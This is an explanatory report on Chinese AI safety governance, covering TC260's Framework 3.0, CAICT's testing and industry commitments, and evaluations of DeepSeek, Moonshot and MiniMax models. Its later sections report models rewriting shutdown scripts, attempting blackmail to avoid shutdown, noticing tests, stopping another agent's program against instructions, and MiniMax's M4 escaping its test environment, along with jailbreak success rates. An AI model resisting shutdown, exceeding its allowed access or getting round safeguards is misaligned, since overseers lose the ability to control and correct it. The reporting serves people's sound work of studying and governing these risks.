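The framework has one set of technical measures for each class of risk. Management measures, such as better laws and regulatory sandboxes, apply across the classes. The framework also gives separate advice for four stages of an AI system's life: developing the model, building an application, running it and using it.

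*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China National Radio (CNR), says government departments should improve rules and standards and monitor risks, while companies should build safety into every step from a product's design to its withdrawal. A cybersecurity industry representative adds that industry bodies can collect examples of good practice, pass on news of incidents and draft their own standards. An expert from the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes three layers of testing, in which companies assess themselves, outside testers verify the results, and regulators recheck some of them.

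TC260 says the strength of the measures should depend on the grade of the risk. It bases the grade on the setting in which people use the system, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The principle contains no formula for combining these factors. TC260 introduced the method in version 2.0 and left the regulators of each sector to adapt it. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, called that version "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic".

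Suppose Grey Willow, the fictional start-up from the last section, sells hospitals an agent that monitors medicine stocks and orders more. The grades "low", "medium" and "high" below are part of the example, not TC260's own.

1. Setting: high. If the agent orders the wrong drug or forgets one, patients may go without treatment.
2. Level of intelligence: medium. The agent predicts demand, picks a supplier and pays without asking anyone, but it does only this one job. A program that merely alerts a pharmacist when a shelf is nearly empty would rate low.
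3. Scale: low. Only two hospitals use the agent, and their staff could quickly borrow medicine from a third.

A reasonable overall grade is medium. Grey Willow might test the agent in-house, keep a record of every order and require a pharmacist to approve unusually large ones. A year later, 600 hospitals use the same agent. The setting and the software haven't changed, but one bad forecast could now cause a shortage across several provinces, so the grade rises to high. It would then make sense to add an outside test, spot checks by the regulator and regular drills in ordering by hand. Grey Willow could also lower the risk by having a pharmacist approve every order, which would make the agent less autonomous.

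The method works well for products like this one but is less suited to a new frontier model that only its developer uses. Such a model has no customers and no particular setting, so two of the three factors barely apply and its grade has to depend on its level of intelligence. Yet the models that broke out into real systems did so during tests. TC260 leaves the list of factors open, so a regulator could add one for dangerous abilities.

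### The appendices on agents and trustworthy AI

An appendix of three pages covers the principles of grading. The longest appendix, at nine pages, is a risk management framework for agents. TC260 sorts the risks of agents into four groups, which are easy to picture with the hospital agent:

- Identity and permissions: a thief steals the agent's login and orders opioids, or the hospital has given the agent access to patient records it doesn't need.
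- Reasoning and planning: the agent misunderstands an instruction to save money and stops buying an expensive but vital drug.
- Use of tools: an attacker tampers with the price list that the agent consults.
- Memory: the agent wrongly remembers a delivery that never came, or leaks confidential information it has stored.

Testing only the model's answers would miss most of these problems, because they come from the agent's accounts, tools and records. The CAC and other agencies had already issued guidelines for agents in May 2026.

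The last appendix sets out basic principles for trustworthy AI in two pages. TC260 first included such an appendix in 2.0, with human control at the top of the list. People were to be able to control an AI system at critical stages and keep the final decision. Sheehan and Singer note that 2.0 also proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The shutdown cases in 3.0 show that a stop button may not work if an agent can edit the script behind it, so the control has to be somewhere the agent can't reach.

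### What changed from 1.0 to 3.0

| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle | Models have reportedly resisted shutdown and deceived testers; AI shows signs of speeding up its own progress |
| Open-weight models | No substantial discussion | Flaws spread to other systems; criminals can train malicious models | Users can remove safeguards, and developers can't repair every copy; closed models are hard to audit |
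| Jobs | AI changes "traditional views on employment" | Labour loses value, and demand for traditional labour falls sharply | Effects on the structure of society are a secondary risk; the preface doesn't list jobs among the new dangers |

AI Safety in China lists two classes of risk in version 1.0 of the framework, inherent and application. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng writes that 2.0 extended the framework to derivative risks and that 3.0 pays closer attention to agents. Geopolitechs finds all three classes in 1.0, so the difference may be partly one of headings. It compares 1.0 to a declaration and 2.0 to an instruction manual, because 2.0 contained more than 30 measures for the stages of a system's life, such as ways to return to an earlier version of a model and checks on outside tools for security flaws.

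The official wording on loss of control has become more concrete. In 1.0, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, develops self-awareness and competes with people for control. In 2.0, it added a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the new principle in 2.0 to threats to human survival and to AI "breaking loose", according to The Straits Times. In 3.0, TC260 describes behaviour that has reportedly happened, much of it in tests. Such behaviour can occur when a model pursues its task too persistently, even without self-awareness or a sudden leap in intelligence.

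In version 2.0, TC260 also used "loss of control" for the risk that extremists might obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons through AI. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed admission that AI training takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses. TC260 proposed keeping such sensitive data out of the training set. This measure is more specific than most in the framework, and a tester could at least partly check it.

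According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 was the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models. In 3.0, TC260 compares the weaknesses of open and closed models. A closed model's developer designs the safeguards alone, so outsiders can hardly check them and users can't adapt them. An open model's safeguards may not last once other people have the weights. Both points are fair, but the comparison also suits Chinese companies, which promote their open models partly by saying that security teams can inspect them.

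Version 3.0 may also be stricter about how people use open models. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the text of a state television interview with Wen, the interviewer says 3.0 prohibits certain acts when downloading or using these models, and calls the prohibitions "red lines". However, the framework is voluntary and has no penalties of its own for violating them.

Of the three versions, 2.0 addresses jobs most directly. Version 1.0 mentioned employment in a vague sentence alongside fertility and education. A year later, TC260 wrote of a "significant decline in demand for traditional labor". It also worried that reliance on AI would weaken people's ability to learn, do research and create by themselves. The preface of 3.0 says AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, which is probably the change that matters most for employment, but the new dangers it lists are cyberattacks,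 harm in the physical world and self-improvement.

### Does a voluntary framework matter?

Although Framework 3.0 is voluntary, Wen calls it a benchmark that regulators may use when they supervise companies. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), another text of the television interview, Wen compares it to a ruler and argues that companies can also gain users' trust by following it. That is plausible for a company that already deals with the CAC, but a company that sees no commercial benefit can ignore the framework's advice until a regulator uses it as a benchmark.

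Vague countermeasures are another problem. AI Safety in China found that the technical measures in 1.0 largely lacked provisions for frontier risks, even though TC260 had listed them. 2.0 proposed only more thorough assessment to address the spread of flaws from open models, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. Tests also do not yet exist for everything in 3.0. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC data centre that helped draft it, told state television that China still urgently needs routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards, CNR reported three days after the release.

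Earlier versions of the framework foreshadowed later standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 came out, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Standards for labelling AI-generated content took effect the same year, and one is mandatory. Sheehan and Singer take this as a sign that the framework is meant mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, despite its English translation. They also point out that TC260 released 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, although a UN meeting was only a week away. It released 3.0 at the same kind of event.

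The labelling rules show that the framework can help predict new rules, but they are little evidence that it causes them. The CAC published its draft labelling rules on 14 September 2024, only five days after version 1.0 of the framework, according to AI Safety in China. The draft built on regulations that already required labels, so work on it must have begun before version 1.0 came out. This makes little difference to a company that only wants to anticipate new rules. But the labelling example doesn't show that a new concern, such as deceptive models, will become a binding rule just because TC260 has included it in the framework.

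Risk grading is a better test of whether the framework leads to standards, because the method was new in version 2.0. Ten days after that version came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. The framework did lead to standards work, but that work was still unfinished more than six months later. In April 2026, AI Safety in China reported that grading was still on the committee's list of priorities, along with agent safety and model safeguards.

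A standard on deceptive models would probably take longer than either, because deception is harder to check for than a missing label. A model that detects that it is being tested can behave well until the test ends.

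## What does CAICT do?

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) does part of the testing and standards work that TC260's framework calls for. It also advises the industry ministry (MIIT) and runs the alliance through which Chinese AI companies make voluntary safety promises. It can't enforce any of this, yet DigiChina's *China Academy for Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)* (2018) credits it with "an outsized influence" on China's technology sector.

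### Influence without legal power

CAICT's *产品服务导册* (2021), a catalogue of its services, describes it as a research institution directly under MIIT. Such a body is a *shiye danwei* (事业单位), a public institution that provides services such as research or education but is not a government department. CAICT therefore can't license an AI service, fine a company or take a model off the market. Grey Willow, the fictional start-up, would have to register with the Cyberspace Administration (CAC) even if it earned a CAICT certificate, and once registered it could launch even if it had failed CAICT's tests.

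CAICT's influence comes from its many roles. According to the catalogue, it took a leading part in drafting 17 national and 112 ministry documents between 2013 and mid-2021. It also offers testing, certification and consulting to governments and companies. Its laboratory brand is best known for mobile networks, according to the profile *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)* by the Car Connectivity Consortium, an industry group. DigiChina says that CAICT's experts contributed to the Cybersecurity Law and that CAICT takes part in official security reviews of network products. In March 2026, TC260 made Wei Kai of CAICT a vice-chair of its new working group on AI safety.

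CAICT has direct access to companies through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). CAICT provides the alliance's secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is its secretary-general. CAICT can therefore propose a practice, persuade companies to promise to follow it, help write it into a standard and then test their products. Some AIIA promises have preceded regulation. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) traces the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to recommendations and an industry pledge that AIIA working groups, led by CAICT officials, produced in 2019 and 2020.

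### What the companies promised

AIIA launched its AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024. The text from the China AI Industry Alliance (2024) lists 17 first signatories:

- Large technology companies: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, the cloud business of ByteDance
- Newer model developers: DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI
- Older AI companies: iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime and 4Paradigm
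- A security company, 360, and two telecoms companies, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary

They made six promises:

1. Put a named leader and a specialist team in charge of safety, and manage risks from development through deployment. Each company sets its own "realistic" risk baselines and takes "appropriate" precautions when it releases an open model.
2. Have experts attack each model before its release or update, a practice known as red-teaming. For large models, also test reasoning, decision-making and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.
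3. Look for poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and restrict access to it.
4. Monitor the hardware and software that run the AI, carry out regular penetration tests and prepare for incidents.
5. Tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
6. Study the risks of frontier applications such as agents and embodied AI, and share the findings.

In July 2025, CAICT and other members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presented an expanded version. It added a seventh promise, to cooperate internationally, spread AI skills and help narrow the gap in access to AI. The sixth promise now included preventing misuse in "high-risk scenarios", but it no longer mentioned agents or embodied AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), an issue of the AI Safety in China newsletter, notes that the new text doesn't define the frontier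 risks it is meant to prevent. Five companies also joined the original 17: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the network equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An Xin. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is on neither list.

DeepSeek's absence from this second round probably means little, though AI Frontiers treated it as a bad sign. CAICT's announcement of the framework (2025) lists no company signatories. It names the members of CnAISDA as the framework's initiators, and none of them is a company. A reader commenting on AI Frontiers' article objected similarly that the July text was a plan for follow-up work that companies had not yet signed. The reader added that DeepSeek was among the companies that reported in July on how they had carried out the original promises.

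### Evidence that companies keep their promises

CAICT asked the signatories to explain by 15 March 2025 how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It also encouraged them to share how they evaluated risk, and referred to policies in which OpenAI and Anthropic tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Concordia AI saw this follow-up as a sign that CAICT was serious (*AI Safety in China #19*, 2025).

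Eighteen companies disclosed their practices in July 2025, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a report on AI safety governance. If all 18 were signatories, four of the 22 signatories had disclosed nothing. CAICT and AIIA put summaries of 43 common practices on a website, but Concordia AI found them generic and learned little about any single company. The disclosures are evidence that most signatories answered CAICT's request, but an outsider couldn't use them to check whether Baidu, for example, red-teams every update.

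CAICT says it will follow up with tests and more disclosures. The tests would be better evidence than the disclosures if CAICT names the companies, because a company can have a safety team in name only, and the first promise lets each company choose the baseline it judges itself against.

### How the commitments compare with Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, probably inspired the Chinese commitments. Singer finds similar promises on red-teaming, transparency and research in both, some in identical words. The Chinese commitments go further on data, infrastructure and open models.

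The Seoul commitments are stricter on the worst dangers. Signatories must identify thresholds at which a model's risks become unacceptable and say what they will do if a model reaches one. The Chinese text calls only for "risk baselines". Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI. This explanation fits the government's emphasis on growth, but it's a guess about motives.

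Zhipu (Z.ai) was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories by spring 2025, and in October AI Frontiers wrote that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. A month later, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded that Zhipu had published a safety framework and was putting it into practice. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not signed.

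In early February 2026, thirteen companies signed a separate set of Chinese commitments on agents, again under AIIA's leadership. AI Safety in China does not name the companies or give the wording of the commitments, so it is unclear whether the companies promised anything more specific than in 2024. AIIA has also begun to collect good practices from cloud providers that host agents and to test the security of their platforms.

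### Why loss of control ranks below data leaks

On 24 November 2025, CAICT published a research report on AI safety. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT sorts AI risks into several categories and singles out "frontier risks" that arise in the model itself. These are resistance to alignment (attempts to make a model follow human intentions) and the development of self-awareness. For self-awareness, CAICT cites AI agents that talked to each other in a non-human language. This is weak evidence, because programs can exchange data in a compact code without being aware of anything.

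CAICT then ranks risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology.

| Priority | What puts a risk at this level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe and likely, and already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Likely, with mature technology, but less severe | Chatbots that leak data in certain industries |
| Medium to low | Very severe, but unlikely soon and dependent on immature technology | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) that becomes self-aware or escapes control |
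| Low | Limited in reach, or tied to uses that are still at the proof-of-concept stage | AI applications in emerging fields |

CAICT thus ranks loss of control below a chatbot that leaks data because it expects loss of control to come later, even though it considers the possible harm far greater. It still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. The ranking is a sensible guide to what a company should fix this year, but it is less suitable for deciding what to research, because a defence against a very severe risk may take years to develop. Maturity and likelihood also overlap, since a technology that doesn't work yet can't do much damage soon, so counting both pushes future risks further down the list.

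The report leaves out the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Concordia AI found this surprising, because Yu had warned of these dangers in Shanghai four months earlier.

CAICT's January 2026 report, a different document with a similar title, advises companies on managing the risks of developing, deploying and using AI, with examples from finance, medicine, transport, energy and telecommunications. It also gives figures for the resistance to shutdown that TC260 later described in Framework 3.0. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 avoided being shut down in 7 of 100 trials. In another, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down in up to 84 percent of trials. The report mentions environments that mislead a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, for models that behave better when they notice they are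 being tested.

The tests were staged, and none of the models was an AGI, but the results still weaken the case for treating loss of control mainly as a problem of future technology.

### Can coding models help attackers?

CAICT has done much more practical work on cyberattacks. In 2025 it tested 15 open-weight models that can write code: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It used three kinds of task to look for both malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware. It released results in July and included the full set in the November report.

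| Task | What the model does | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Text to code | Writes a program from a request in ordinary language | Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes |
| Code to code | Rewrites an existing program | Models resisted malicious rewriting tasks 53.7% of the time |
| Code to text | Explains a program in words | Models made errors, but CAICT considered the potential for misuse lower |

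When testers used more advanced tricks to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", apparently the best grade. It rated the group as medium risk overall.

The first finding matters most for security, because someone who can't program could get a working attack from about one request in three. But Concordia AI's account doesn't give the number of prompts, so readers can't work out how precise the 32.7 percent is. It also omits the rule for assigning the four grades, which makes it hard to tell how much worse a high-risk model is than a medium-risk one.

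The test mainly measured how well the models' safeguards worked, and skilled users can remove safeguards from an open-weight model. A refusal rate is therefore a better guide to what casual users can get from a model than to what a criminal group can do with it. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### The 2026 evaluations

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. The first version covered some unusual subjects, such as whether a model asks for power or shows hostility to humanity. The results CAICT published in 2025 covered only hallucinations (invented answers) and coding models. In one hallucination test, all 15 models gave invented answers more than 10 percent of the time, according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese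 writing on AI. CAICT's January report puts the rate above 30 percent for models that also handle images or other media.

On 10 February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark, which added tests for deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also added tests for agents and for particular industries, such as energy and finance. Three months earlier, CAICT had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

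The evaluations that CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of this list. Companies register their products, CAICT tests them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) lists five categories:

- the AI itself, including the safety of coding models
- platforms for developing large models
- applications, such as AI smartphones
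- AI that does security work, such as agents that automate it
- infrastructure, with a test of the "AI coding autonomy rate"

According to ChinAI, the announcement gave few other details, so the number of prompts and the pass marks are unclear. AI Safety in China summarises one set of results from the first quarter of 2026 for agents that run on a user's own device. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. A test that checked only the agents' answers would have missed this weakness. CAICT didn't name the products, so buyers can't use the results to choose between them.

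### The benchmark of July 2026

In July 2026, another institute under MIIT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began to build its own safety benchmark and was recruiting companies and experts to help (Richard Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). Chen's article doesn't mention CAICT, so there is no evidence that it helped design the benchmark. CAICT could have joined later as one of the outside experts.

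The centre argued that existing test frameworks don't meet the complex needs of safety governance and that companies need a standard platform to help them comply. It plans to assess models for content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Automated tools will stress-test the models and feed them large numbers of unusual inputs under human supervision. The aims include reducing hallucinations and data leaks and making models more resistant to "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

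The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the registration standard, GB/T 45654-2025, so the centre probably took its list from the standard. If so, the benchmark would help a company like Grey Willow prepare for registration but would share the standard's gaps on biological weapons and loss of control. CAICT's version 2.0 is broader, at least as described.

MIIT now has two institutes working on overlapping benchmarks. CAICT itself complained in January that Chinese testers had no agreed methods, datasets or measures, which made their results hard to compare. A second benchmark could make comparison harder unless the institutes coordinate.

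### Can CAICT test the companies it works with?

In its service catalogue, CAICT calls itself both a think tank for the state and a platform for industrial development. It drafts documents for a ministry whose interest in AI is mainly industrial, runs an alliance of AI companies, and offers testing and certification to AI companies. These roles give it reasons to avoid results that would embarrass a leading company or slow the adoption of its products.

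CAICT's publications show these ties. Four people affiliated with CAICT, AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security wrote the January report, according to ChinAI. In it, CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for their guidance, support and help. All three companies signed the AI Safety Commitments, and Alibaba made nine of the 15 coding models that CAICT had tested. Ant Group, another signatory, worked with CAICT to test DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6 percent of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories.

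None of this shows that CAICT has softened a result, and some of its findings are unflattering. It rated only four of the 15 coding models better than medium risk, and it named the three developers. The bigger weakness is in what it tests and publishes. Companies choose whether to register for the 2026 evaluations, so those that expect a bad result can stay away. CAICT also keeps most individual results anonymous, which hides the worst performers from customers and journalists.

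Anonymity may be why companies take part. ChinAI compared three Chinese safety benchmarks in 2025 and judged CAICT's the best for regular updates, partly because AIIA helps bring companies in. In the January report, CAICT argues for close cooperation, saying that no company can control AI risks alone and that the industry lacks a way for leading companies to develop tests with smaller ones. Testers need the companies' technical knowledge, but a company that helps design a test can steer it away from its own weak points.

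The existing safeguards are weak. Signatories of the commitments accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the commitments contain no procedure for complaints or inspections. Neither ChinAI nor Concordia AI mentions an outside check of CAICT's results. CAICT could make such checks easier by publishing its scoring rules, the number of prompts and a sample of them, while keeping the other prompts secret so that developers can't train their models to pass.

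When TC260 released Framework 3.0, an expert proposed three layers of testing, which would also help because regulators would recheck some of the outside testers' work. The CAC would be a better choice than MIIT to recheck CAICT's results, because CAICT is MIIT's own institute.

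## How safe are Chinese frontier models, and what do their developers do?

CAICT keeps most of its test results anonymous, but other Chinese testers name the models they test. The most detailed public results concern DeepSeek. In November 2026, testers reported that its V4 Pro model had weaker dangerous abilities than the strongest rivals, but that attackers could often get past its safeguards. Chinese developers have also begun to hold back some dangerous abilities before they publish a model's weights, though nearly all the information about this comes from the companies themselves.

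### Yellow lines and red lines

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for developers of advanced models, separate from TC260's similarly named framework. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote the guide with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that researches AI safety and advises companies on it. They released the first version at the World AI Conference in July 2025, as AI Frontiers noted, and version 2.0 in July 2026.

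The 2025 version has two kinds of threshold, which create three zones. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk the authors consider intolerable.

| Zone | Where the model stands | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Between the lines | Strengthen the safeguards and deploy the model only under control |
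| Red | Above the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

A model can be in different zones for different risks. The laboratory's first tests covered seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, AI research without human control, deception of the developers, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. None of the recent frontier models it tested in 2025 crossed a red line, though most were in the yellow zone for manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated five of these tests in February with harder scenarios. For example, it examined whether agents become less safe as they add to their own memory and tools.

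The yellow zone is awkward for the many Chinese developers that publish their models' weights, because they then can't control who uses the models. If one of their models reaches the yellow line, they may have to act as if it had reached the red one, at least when deciding whether to publish it.

DeepSeek has come closest to adopting the framework. The risk policy it published on 3 December 2026 refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). But DeepSeek uses its own tier system to decide on releases, so it has borrowed from the framework without agreeing to follow it.

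### A risk index for each model

Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitor, a platform that tracks Chinese and foreign models in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each model gets a risk index in each area, which dangerous abilities raise and good safeguards lower. A model that knows how to make a nerve agent but reliably refuses to explain it can get a lower index than a less knowledgeable model that answers every question.

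The first results came out in late 2025. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that over the previous year, the highest index reached by any model rose by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. These figures sound worse than they are, because a record can't fall, and a single bad model from one reckless developer would raise it even if every other developer improved.

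In its report for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that misuse usually begins with a request that a model can learn to refuse, whereas loss of control can begin with an ordinary task, such as tidying up a server, that gives the model no reason to refuse.

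In August, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, so some of the rise could come from new tests or a new scoring method. The increase therefore doesn't establish that the danger itself rose severalfold over the summer.

A single index can also hide the difference between a weak model with no safeguards and a strong model with good ones, because both can get the same score. This difference matters a great deal for open models. Once developers publish the weights, users can remove the strong model's safeguards, making it much more dangerous than the weak one.

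### What Concordia AI found in DeepSeek's V4 Pro

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) assesses capability and safeguards separately. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests. The fee was agreed in advance and did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek had no say over the findings. Concordia AI compared the model with its predecessor and with Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

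| Area | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model helps users find and exploit security flaws but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | It beats human baselines on some tests and can help with failed laboratory work or with reading DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemical risks | It knows a lot of chemistry but does not match the best models on hard reasoning or hazardous compounds |
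| Harmful manipulation | Its attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's, but it is clearly more willing than other models to try |
| Loss of control | It has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long |

In all five areas, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed model and the best open model. This suggests that DeepSeek added little to the world's risks by releasing it, because someone looking for the most dangerous open model would have chosen another.

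The results on safeguards are less reassuring. When Concordia AI tested the model with adaptive jailbreaks, in which attackers revise their prompts in response to refusals, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails, the extra filters around a hosted model, improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points and helped most with biological risks. With guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but it broke safety rules much more often without them.

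DeepSeek's app runs its model behind filters, but a company that downloads the weights gets no filters unless it builds its own.

### Models that block their own shutdown

In 40 percent of relevant cases in the assessment, V4 Pro without guardrails rewrote the script meant to shut it down. TC260 described this behaviour in Framework 3.0 without naming a model, and this assessment, by a Chinese tester, reports it in a leading Chinese model.

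Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, had found something similar a month earlier. It ran 34 evaluations on V4.1 Flash, another DeepSeek model, through the public API. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that DeepSeek gave the group no money, free computing or special access.

| Tester | Model | Condition | How often the model blocked shutdown |
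|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | V4 Pro 0813 | No guardrails | 40% |
| Concordia AI | V4 Pro 0813 | With guardrails | 12% |
| Fangcun AI | V4.1 Flash-1017 | Warned that shutdown was imminent | 39% |
| Fangcun AI | V4.1 Flash-1017 | Told to allow shutdown | 2% |

The 40 and 39 percent figures are probably close by coincidence, since the models and tests were different. The drop from 39 to 2 percent after one sentence of instruction suggests that the model did not have a strong drive to survive. Fangcun's researchers attribute its behaviour to a "drive to finish the job".

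The problem can still cause harm, and better instructions won't easily fix it. During a long task in another of Fangcun's tests, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, although the testers had told it not to interfere with that agent.

Both groups noticed that the models often seemed to detect that they were being tested, especially in Concordia AI's shutdown test. This could make the percentages too low or too high. A model may behave better during a test, as TC260 warned, or it may treat the situation as a puzzle and rewrite the script because nothing real is at stake. The percentages are therefore good evidence that the behaviour occurs, but they don't reliably show how often it would happen in an office.

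The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) puts less weight on this sort of risk for now. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report the institute helped to write, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) call misuse, false information and failures of critical systems the most pressing concerns, because these already do real damage. CAICT, whose staff contributed to the report, ranked the risks in much the same way in 2025. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* says researchers don't understand well enough what could trigger a catastrophe, but it also asks developers to set capability thresholds before deployment and to keep the option of shutting a system down. The DeepSeek results suggest that developers need to test the shutdown option too.

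### Are American models safer?

Chinese frontier models may be less safe on average than American ones, but American models vary widely. In the Risk Monitor's first results, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices in every area. The indices of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models jumped early in the year and later fell for cyberattacks.

Results from Beijing-AISI's own benchmark, ForesightSafety Bench, complicate the comparison between Chinese and American models. Jailbreak attacks succeeded against Claude models in a negligible share of cases, but against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in more than 30 percent, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *The Safety Tests Frontier AI Actually Fails* (2026). Llama had appeared almost perfectly safe when testers made the same requests without jailbreaks. Claude, however,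 often failed tests of how agents use their autonomy, and it nearly always told users what they wanted to hear. These models are from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of the present ranking, but the differences between American companies were as large as any plausible difference between the two countries.

How a model is released probably explains more about its safety than its country of origin does. Llama, an American open model, had the same weakness that Concordia AI later found in DeepSeek's model: its safeguards worked until someone tried to get around them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models on their own servers, where they can add filters and cut off abusive customers. The release method isn't the whole explanation, because Google also keeps Gemini on its servers.

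Some foreign assessments focus on national security rather than how safely the models behave. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from an American think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to American national security. A Chinese model that never misbehaved could still be a threat in this sense if it made the Chinese state or its companies stronger.

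### Training without hacking data

Moonshot has taken the best-documented safety measure of any Chinese developer. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related material, but not general coding, from the training data and from the environments in which the model practises tasks. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

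Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version it had trained without these precautions. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent and the other version 90.5 percent. K3.1 Pro still scored higher than its predecessor, so the precautions slowed the growth of hacking ability from one model to the next but did not reverse it.

This modest effect is not surprising, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and Moonshot wants to sell a good programming model. The method still has an advantage over guardrails, since whatever the model failed to learn is also missing from the downloaded copy. A determined group could later train the copy on hacking data, but that takes money and expertise, which leaving out a filter does not require.

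The timing suggests a second motive. A week earlier, the government had proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict tools that find security flaws, which gave a company that publishes its weights worldwide a good commercial reason to show restraint.

MiniMax went further with its M4 model in December. In the company's own tests, M4 broke published cryptographic schemes with no known breaks, found many serious flaws in widely used open-source code, and combined several flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version. It will offer them separately to a small number of approved research institutions in China.

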